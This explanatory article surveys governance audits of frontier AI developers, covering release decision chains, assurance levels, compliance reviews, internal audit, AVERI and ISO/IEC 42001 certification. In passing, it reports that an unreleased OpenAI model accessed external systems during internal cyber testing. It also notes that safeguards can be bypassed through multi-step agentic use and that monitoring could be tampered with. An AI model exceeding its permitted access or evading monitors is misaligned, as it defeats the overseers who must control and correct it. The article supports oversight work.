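# Governance audits of AI developers' risk management and safety decisions

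## What a governance audit of an AI developer examines

A governance audit of an AI developer is a structured examination, against stated criteria, of how the company makes, records and oversees its safety decisions. The auditor checks how the company identifies dangers, who may approve a release, whether a worried engineer can reach someone with power to act, and what the board of directors gets to see. When a model is tested by giving it tasks and measuring what it does, the governance auditor looks at who chose the test, who read the result and what they decided afterwards, rather than running the test.

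*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed governance audits of the company, model audits of the trained model before release, and application audits of the products that other firms build on it. The governance auditor would review whether the company's structures are adequate, create a dated trail of documents covering the model's development, and map who is responsible for what. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as verifying that "the right decisions are made by the right people with the right information". It rates governance audits as the cheapest kind of audit of an AI company because they rely on interviews, documents and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one real decision from start to finish through the people and records involved.

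An auditor would naturally start with the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model shows them. METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had provisions on accountability. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Most of the twelve focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or extreme damage, though some statutes define the term with their own numerical thresholds.

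### From a suspected danger to a release

Developers organize these decisions differently, but the companies that have published their process follow much the same sequence, beginning with identifying risks. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) advise developers to start with risks already in the literature and then have red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) explore the model without a fixed list. Each risk goes into a risk register, the company's running list of risks. In their framework, each entry names the risk's owner and records the risk's level before and after safeguards, the measurements that would signal growing danger or a failing safeguard, and a plan with deadlines and resources. Gomez and colleagues offer an invented register of five entries. An auditor would ask why one of them, the risk that a test misses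 a dangerous capability, has a rating of 10 and a rising trend but no date of last assessment.

Staff then test the model and compare the results with the thresholds in the framework. The auditor needs to know which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried to draw the capability out, and whether the company released that version.

The next step is advice, which at OpenAI comes from the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI, the group reviews two written reports, one of them on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation.

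Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report, which is the developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report. These reports appear every three to six months rather than with each model, so an auditor who wants to know who approved a particular release has to look for a separate decision, which is also among the officer's duties. Whoever approves a release should leave a sign-off record showing who agreed to it, when, on what evidence and with what conditions.

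The board sits above the executives. At OpenAI, a board committee on safety and security oversees major releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay one until its concerns are resolved. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer approve the risk report first, then share it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust need to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. An auditor would therefore read OpenAI's minutes to see whether the committee has ever used its power to delay, or seriously considered it, and Anthropic's to see whether the papers arrived promptly and what the directors did with them.

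Finally, an audit examines escalation paths, the routes by which safety concerns travel from the people who have them to someone with power to act. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to a choice of recipients, anonymously if they prefer, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports, substantiated or not. Incidents should also lead to changes in the earlier steps. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company tightened its controls, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a stage of training) and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

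The table sets out the record each step should leave. Several of the checks adapt a longer list by Gomez and colleagues.

| Step | Record | A check the auditor can make |
|---|---|---|
| Staff identify a risk | Register entry with owner, ratings, safeguards and plan | Does the risk have a current owner and a recent assessment? |
| Staff test the model | Unredacted test and red-team reports, with the model version | Is the version they tested the one the company released? |
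| Safety group advises | Written recommendation, including any dissent | Did a release go ahead over an unresolved concern? |
| Executive approves | Sign-off record | Did the decision stay within the framework's thresholds? |
| Board oversees | Unredacted minutes and the papers directors received | Did the framework ever halt or change a release? |
| Incident feeds back | Incident report with cause and remedy | Did anyone change a safeguard or the policy afterwards? |

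Most of these checks require more than documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff across the company to learn how people make decisions in practice.

### Criteria, evidence and findings

Auditing has a settled vocabulary that long predates the AI industry. ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, gives current definitions in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Audit criteria are the requirements with which the auditor compares practice, and they can come from a law, a published standard or the organization's own policies. Audit evidence is records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria,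 and it indicates conformity or nonconformity. When the criteria are legal requirements, auditors use the term "compliance" instead of "conformity".

For example, Anthropic's policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to "promptly" share an approved risk report with the board and the trust. That rule is the audit criterion, and a dated message with the report attached would be evidence. If the message went out seven weeks after the approval, the auditor would probably record a nonconformity, but would first have to decide what "promptly" means, since the policy gives no number of days. The auditor would also have to establish which version of the policy applied at the time, because Anthropic put five into effect between February and July 2026.

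An audit's finding can depend on which criteria the auditor uses. Campos and colleagues hold that the executive who runs the risk process should not also make the risk decisions, because an adviser with a stake in a decision is a poor check on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and also approves deployments. An auditor using Campos and colleagues' framework would have reason to record a nonconformity, but one using Anthropic's own policy would not, because the policy gives the officer both duties.

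A useful audit finding includes more than a pass or a fail. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, the auditor finds that a company's incident logs keep too little of the conversations involved, and that routine deletion had removed key data before anyone investigated. The sample also gives a medium risk rating, the likely consequence, a recommendation to keep flagged sessions for longer, management's reply with a due date, and an owner.

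The auditor then has to state how much confidence the conclusions deserve. Reasonable assurance means the evidence was sufficient and appropriate to support them. Limited assurance is weaker and applies when the auditor did less work or had less access. A reader who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell which the company received.

### Following the rules, and whether the rules work

Conformity means that a developer's practice matches the criteria, even if the criteria are poor. If a framework calls for one afternoon of testing, a developer that tests for one afternoon conforms. Adequacy means that the criteria and controls are sufficient to keep the risk acceptable, and one afternoon of testing may not be enough for that.

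Anthropic's policy separates reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy. About once a year, Anthropic is to commission a compliance review, in which an outside party assesses whether the company is keeping to its own safety framework. Under the policy, this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside experts consider adequacy separately, by commenting on the reasoning in a risk report and stating where they disagree. Anthropic commits to this expert review only in certain circumstances, chiefly when a report covers models able to automate AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Mökander and colleagues, by contrast, include both tasks in the governance audit.

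Auditors assess both the design of a control and its operating effectiveness. To assess the design, they ask whether the control would manage the risk if everybody followed it. To assess operating effectiveness, they look for proof that it worked in practice over a period. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. Investigators of its 2017 data breach found documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but they also found that attackers had exploited known vulnerabilities the company had left unpatched. An auditor who asked only for the policies might well have passed Equifax and missed the problem that its patching records would have revealed.

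Operating effectiveness is harder to establish for an AI developer's largest decisions than for something like software patching, because there are so few of them. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a year of records contains three or four release decisions, compared with perhaps thousands of patches. Some controls may not operate during the period. For example, a board committee with the power to delay a release may not have used it because every release was ready, or because the directors were unwilling to delay one. The auditor will need the minutes and interviews to judge which explanation is more likely.

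### Who carries out the audit

Internal audit is a function inside the company that checks governance and controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. The auditors need not be employees, and the audit is still internal because they do it on the company's behalf. Gomez and colleagues describe companies that outsource some or all of their internal audit work. The British bank Monzo, for example, started with a fully outsourced function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

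A customer or business partner can also audit a developer, or hire someone to do so, before relying on its models. ISO calls this a second-party audit. The customer has an interest in the result and will focus on what affects its own business, which may not include dangers to the public.

A third-party auditor is an outside body with no stake in the result. ISO counts both government agencies and the firms that certify organizations against a standard as third parties. Reviewers from outside a company can still have a stake in the result, and Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone who works there. An outside audit doesn't have to produce a public document. Mökander and colleagues expect the full report to go to the developer's management and directors, and selected evidence to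 go to regulators and firms that build on the model.

When Gomez and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, they found outside experts testing particular models and certifying information security at AI developers, but little evidence that anyone was checking governance across a whole company or adherence to safety frameworks. The Illinois audit mandate, the White House accord and company policy now all address outside reviewers.

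### Four views of what to audit

People who want outside scrutiny of AI developers disagree about what it should examine and who should do it. Brundage and colleagues would audit the whole organization, arguing that an accurate examination of one model or procedure can still mislead about the company's overall risk. Others would certify the management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organization pursues an objective such as safety. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. A third group would focus on the evidence that a model is safe and treat the process behind it as secondary. Some would have government examiners do the work, using government standards.

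Much of the disagreement is about facts. Auditing the organization makes sense only if outsiders can reconstruct how the developer actually made a decision, learn whether staff warnings reached senior leaders, and obtain the confidential records they need. Certification depends on a link between good process and safe outcomes. Reviewers who examine the risk evidence directly must be able to notice a catastrophic risk that the developer never wrote down. The case for government examiners rests partly on whether a private auditor can obtain the same records and stay independent of the company paying it.

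## The case for independent audits of the whole developer

People who want to audit the whole developer argue that much of the danger arises inside the company, where an auditor who tests only the released product will miss it. Staff may use an unreleased model with fewer restrictions than the public version. A thief may copy a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Managers with a launch date to meet may press a safety team to approve a model before the team has finished testing it.

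Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one of its parts. The easiest way to make this error is to examine the best-behaved system. A developer runs many versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a good result for the flagship is weak evidence about the others. Results also go out of date when engineers relax a filter or connect the same model to a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software directs it through a long series of actions. Strong protection around the public service doesn't help if an intruder steals the weights from a poorly guarded research server and runs the model without any safeguards. At least two leading developers have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

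The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a well-controlled system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to consider the models, the computing hardware and the company's governance together. If a developer can't account for its computing power, it may have trained a model the auditor has never heard of. Governance matters partly because the auditor needs it to judge how far to trust the other evidence. Before relying on a test report, for example, the auditor needs to know who wrote it and what pressures the writer was under. Brundage and colleagues consider these errors predictable, but they argue from how developers work and don't count audits that went wrong in this way.

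### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They want auditors to cover catastrophic risk as well as other harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

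Each report would state the audit's depth as one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor receives | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, with some safeguards off; an organization chart; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
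| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; unredacted safety arguments; decision records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
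| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The largest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, nobody could carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. They thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They modeled AAL-4 on the verification of arms control treaties and suggested that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety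 agreement.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Those developers might include any company that, within the past year, has produced a system less than three months behind the best one at the time. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

An auditor's access to safety decisions would also depend on the assurance level. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the organization chart and ask key staff who reports to whom. At AAL-2, the auditor could also confirm that the company had followed its release procedure for a particular model. At AAL-3, the auditor would review decisions to train a model, deploy it or grant an exception to a safety rule while the company was making them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough governance review once or twice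 a year, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. If the company withheld a record without good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it.

The proposal lacks audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require developers to have some kind of policy. Until better standards exist, auditors will often have to judge a developer by rules the developer wrote.

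### Reviewing compliance with the safety framework

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) accept that limit in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They propose voluntary compliance reviews and leave adequacy to a separate review. By May 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to increase compliance, and cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about a problem they have not raised with senior management. Directors would learn whether managers were following the framework, and so would other staff if they could read a lightly redacted report. Rival developers also have an interest in knowing this, because some define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors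 have released.

The design of a review comes down to six questions, and Homewood and colleagues offer three sets of answers.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| With what information? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents, internal reports and staff interviews | All of these, with operational records and technical systems |
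| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a full list of specific controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result in public, a summary to key stakeholders | A summary in public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
| How do the findings affect its decisions? | They delay nothing | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
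| When? | As the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) appear in every column because they have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but Homewood and colleagues rate their knowledge of frontier AI as low. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, in 2025, had no experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviewing staff and gathering evidence, and lawyer-client privilege can protect what they find. Hiring two kinds of firm fills the gaps in expertise but makes it less clear who is responsible if the review misses something.

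The choice of method matters because safety frameworks contain a lot of vague language. Homewood and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before a final decision. No reviewer could find a breach of that sentence, because the company complies whether it consults anyone or not. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger a definite action. Reviewers can also translate the framework into specific controls and check each one, or into processes that they rate for maturity. If the company has no internal documents that explain what a commitment means, the reviewer may have to report that nobody can determine whether the company complied.

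The minimalist review, which Homewood and colleagues include as a cheaper way to begin, would provide very little assurance. The reviewer would read about how the company intends to govern itself but see no records of what people did, and the public would learn only that a review had happened. A company that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed, so outsiders should give the announcement almost no weight.

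### Internal audit

A company makes safety decisions all year, but an outside team visits for only a few weeks or months. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up an internal audit function for more continuous scrutiny. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of audits, based on the company's largest risks, for the board to approve. Internal auditors would report to the board and have direct access to senior management. They are also meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information, which few outsiders can expect.

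The audit plan could cover the models, the systems around them (such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of weights) and the governance of release decisions. Conclusions about a model go out of date fastest because new ways of defeating its safeguards keep appearing, and checking those conclusions requires scarce specialists. Conclusions about governance last longer because reporting lines and decision rights change less often. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different schedules for different subjects, from annual audits to continuous checks. Covering all three areas costs the most, but auditors may then notice when a weakness in one undermines the others.

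They compare staffing the audit function with an in-house team, a fully outsourced one and a mixture of the two. They see advantages in the mixture, with an employee as chief audit executive and outside specialists for particular tasks. The company could then restrict its most sensitive material to a few people and still draw on outsiders' expertise and independence.

Internal audit could also make an outside auditor's work easier. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company review its own compliance first, to find and fix problems before the outside audit. Between outside audits, internal auditors could check whether managers had carried out the outside auditor's recommendations. Brundage and colleagues do not accept internal audit as a substitute, because they consider internal auditors too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues themselves cite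 work by Jonas Schuett on how hard it may be for internal auditors to stay independent in a fast-moving company still led by its founders.

### AVERI since its launch

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is the main organization promoting audits of the whole developer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its founding idea is that AI companies "shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework". In an April *Scaling Laws* interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for examining organizations instead of individual models.

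AVERI is a think tank and does not aim to become a large auditing firm. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described plans to run pilot audits to show the idea could work, leaving others to audit at scale. By launch, AVERI's staff had helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they assess. Brundage called it an early "bronze standard" and wanted a more detailed one to settle practical questions, such as whether auditors should use company-issued laptops. A colleague, Sean McGregor, had developed BenchRisk, a method for judging the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it to a developer's confidential tests and vouch for them without publishing their contents.

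AVERI has since begun work on standards for auditors' access, governance and conflicts of interest. *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a page for applicants to the MATS research mentoring program, also lists work on an oversight body for AI auditors and a regular survey of the field. The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

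The Decoder reported that AVERI had $7.5 million in funding, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage wrote that these donors were former employees or current ones below executive level, and that no single donor provided most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had also offered AVERI free use of their models. Such help is useful for research, but because AVERI wants auditors to disclose their ties to developers, it will have to keep disclosing its own.

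AVERI does not appear to have published findings from a pilot audit by early December 2026. The nearest examples are METR's pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Those pilots are useful experience, but assessing the risk from a company's models is narrower than an AAL-2 audit of the company. Brundage and colleagues' estimates of what such an audit would cost and detect therefore remain largely untested.

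### Objections and replies

An audit takes staff time as well as the auditor's fee. Senior managers have to negotiate the terms, lawyers have to check what the company discloses, and engineers have to stop work for interviews. Homewood and colleagues note that some of this burden is the same whatever the size of the review, so it could be too much for a small developer. They suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and agreeing on expectations at the start. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some costs but not remove them. They also worry that a careful company could lose ground to rivals that skip audits, which is one reason they want the whole industry to take part.

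Finding enough qualified auditors will probably be harder than paying for them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in an interview with Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Demand is also rising quickly. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have voluntarily agreed to hire one by December 31, with no date for finishing the work.

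Brundage and colleagues propose that audit teams draw on several organizations, under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result. They would also accredit auditors and train academics, who already have many of the technical skills. A small audit firm might still refuse the riskiest work for fear of a developer suing it over an unfavorable report, so they recommend limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. These measures will not produce many experienced teams within weeks. At AVERI's launch, Brundage warned against auditors doing low-grade work to meet unrealistic deadlines.

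A poor audit could be worse than none if it persuades directors or the public that a dangerous company is safe. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when they want to keep a client, and there are few frontier developers to replace one they lose. In other fields, rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that specialist AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit. They propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and want the industry to find ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

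A developer that controls what an auditor publishes can mislead readers even if the auditor is honest. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, Reuters reported in October 2026 that both companies had tried to control what independent evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with the right to publish. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture", meaning that the evaluators would come to see things as the staff do. The same objection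 applies to AAL-3, where Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors in the company. As a safeguard at that level, they propose an oversight body that would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long campaigned about the dangers of AI. Rules about fees and share ownership will not address that complaint, but a wider choice of auditors might. Brundage and colleagues want a wider choice for a different reason, which is to keep the field from depending on a few organizations.

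The proposal's main protection against false assurance is to print the audit's level on the report, along with what the auditor did not examine, which will help readers who know what the levels mean. But the proposal recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for the whole industry, and an AAL-1 auditor cannot detect intentional concealment, so many companies will first receive the kind of audit that a dishonest company could most easily pass.

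Finally, every auditor with access to secrets is another person who could leak them or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count covers all kinds of third parties and is not a rate, so it doesn't measure the risk from auditors. Homewood and colleagues propose vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and dividing sensitive material among them. They also point out that banks already let outside firms review their security, and that such reviews can find weaknesses before an attacker does. Showing reviewers less would reduce the developer's exposure further, but would make them more likely to miss a serious problem.

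## The case for certifying the management system under ISO/IEC 42001

An audit of the whole developer needs agreed criteria, trained auditors and a body to supervise them, and most of that is still being planned. People who favor certification can point out that companies can already hire a certifier to audit their AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and the IEC, its sister organization for electrical standards, published the standard in December 2023.

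Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. AVERI wants a body to oversee AI auditors, and several countries already have one for certifiers. Certifiers also return at least once a year and can suspend or withdraw the certificate of a company that has let its management system lapse.

A certificate also saves buyers work, since a bank choosing an AI supplier can ask for one instead of writing its own questionnaire and checking the answers. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO's standards for quality and information security, which many companies already use. India adopted the text unchanged in July 2024, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and European standards bodies did the same in March 2026. Regulators in different countries can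 therefore refer to the same requirements.

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certified companies. She calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark", although she accepts that a certificate doesn't rule out misuse of Claude. She thinks companies have turned to standards because governments have been slow to produce workable rules.

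### What the standard requires

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. The examples in the last column are illustrations of how a frontier developer might meet them.

| Clause | What the company must do | Example at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Define its role, the people affected and the scope of the system | Decide whether the system covers research models |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Refer to the safety framework in the AI policy |
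| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts, set objectives | Decide how much help with a weapon is unacceptable |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Keep proof that the biology testers are qualified |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Reassess a model before giving it internet access |
| 9. Evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Show senior managers the trend in incidents |
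| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Change a safeguard after it fails |

Clause 6 matters most for safety. Under it, the company first sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks, assesses their potential effects on the company, individuals and society, estimates their likelihood where it can, and compares the results with the criteria.

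Suppose a developer finds that a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and judges the risk unacceptable under its criteria. It has to choose a treatment, such as filtering answers about virology and limiting who can use the model. It then works out which controls the treatment needs and compares them with the list in Annex A of the standard, in case it has overlooked one. Designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The developer also has to carry out an impact assessment, which considers how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies.

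Annex A has 38 controls in nine areas, from data quality to relations with suppliers. Several call for things that a governance audit would examine, such as a process for reporting concerns, measures for testing with criteria for their use, and a deployment plan with a check before release that the model meets the company's requirements.

A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, and it can add its own. It records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. This document is a good place for an auditor to start. A developer that left out the process for reporting concerns, for instance, would have to explain why. A developer that included it would have more freedom over how the process works, because it wouldn't have to justify departing from the standard's guidance, which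 recommends anonymity or confidentiality, protection from reprisals and timely escalation to management.

Internal auditors then check, at planned intervals, whether practice matches the standard and the company's own rules. Top management reviews the audit results along with incidents, monitoring data and outside changes, and decides what to improve. Gomez and colleagues want internal auditors to report to the board, but ISO/IEC 42001 only requires that the results reach "relevant managers". Clauses 4 to 10 give the board no separate task, so a company could be certified without its directors seeing any audit findings.

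### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

Certifiers follow two further standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to the certification of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, lists the requirements of both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers seeking accreditation.

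The company first writes a scope statement describing the activities, products and sites it wants the certificate to cover. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also ask before the audit whether the company will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or records of how well a control works. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the company arranges access. This is a stronger position than most outside evaluators of AI models have had, although the certifier decides what counts as adequate and has an incentive to go ahead because the company is paying it.

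In stage 1, the auditors read the documents to learn how the company designed its system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe work and sample records to see whether the system operates in practice. They also have to confirm that the company follows its own policies and procedures. If a developer has made its safety framework part of the management system, the auditors should also check that the developer follows the framework, so certification could cover part of what a compliance review would check.

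Auditors classify a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it doesn't. Suppose a developer requires a written sign-off before every release, and the auditors check four releases. If one sign-off lacks a date, they would probably classify that as minor. If nobody signed off on any of the four, the control isn't working and the nonconformity is likely to be major.

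The company has to analyze the cause of each nonconformity and propose a correction. Auditors can't suggest the cause or the solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity, but it only has to accept the company's plan for correcting minor ones. If it can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

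A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and conducts a recertification audit in the third. The certifier doesn't have to cover the whole system at a surveillance visit, but always checks the company's internal audits, management review, handling of complaints and correction of earlier nonconformities. Between visits, the company must report major changes without delay. The certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint or a change.

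Between annual visits, a developer may release several models and rewrite its safety policy more than once. A certifier could return to find that the policy it audited no longer exists, although it can still check the company's records of how it managed the changes.

The independence rules for certifiers are stricter than any that the young field of AI evaluation has agreed on. A certifier can't advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits. If it has done internal audits for a company, it should wait two years before certifying that company. But the client still pays the certifier and can switch to another one.

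Auditors need at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. They also need 24 hours of audit training and experience auditing other management systems. These requirements are suitable for checking whether a company has a working risk process, but they don't prepare an auditor to judge whether a developer's virology tests are any good. A certifier can bring in technical experts to advise the team, but those experts can't act as auditors.

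### What developers' certificates cover

Anthropic (2025) announced its certification on January 13, 2025. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the American ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. Under the usual timetable, the first surveillance audit was due by about January 2026, and the certificate would run until about January 2028. The certification predates ISO/IEC 42006, so that standard's extra rules for certifiers of AI management systems did not yet apply.

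The announcement describes policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, but it doesn't define the scope of what the auditors examined. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), doesn't give the scope either. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface. That might suggest that the scope centers on those products, but the article doesn't define it. These public descriptions don't establish whether the certificate covers training runs, staff use of unreleased models or the decision to release a new model.

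Reading the certificate should settle at least part of the question, because certifiers have to print the scope on it, along with the version of the Statement of Applicability they used. Anthropic offers a copy through its Trust Center. Anyone can use Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* to check whether a certificate is valid, and certifiers must normally disclose a client's scope on request.

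Other companies' certificates show how narrow a scope can be. Microsoft describes one that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports on another for a service through which customers can use OpenAI's models. That certificate concerns Microsoft's management of the service, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained those models or decided to release them. ServiceNow, a business software company, limits its certificate to the management system behind its own AI products.

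A narrow scope can also change who counts as top management. Under ISO/IEC 42001, if the management system covers only part of an organization, "top management" means the people who run that part. If a developer certified only its enterprise products, the head of the enterprise division could approve the AI policy and lead the management review. The chief executive, who decides whether to release the next frontier model, might have no role in the certified management system.

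ISO/IEC 42006 offers some protection against this by requiring the certifier to make sure that the company's risk assessment covers connections with services outside the scope. An auditor of an enterprise chatbot could reasonably ask how the company knows the underlying model is safe. But asking what the product team received from the research division is a much smaller job than auditing the research division.

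### Does a certificate show that a developer controls catastrophic risk?

Even a certificate that covered the whole company would not show that its risk criteria were strict enough, because the company sets them itself and neither the clauses nor Annex A contains a capability threshold. One developer might refuse to release any model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, while another might release such a model as long as it monitors users. Both could receive the same certificate by writing down their criteria and following them consistently.

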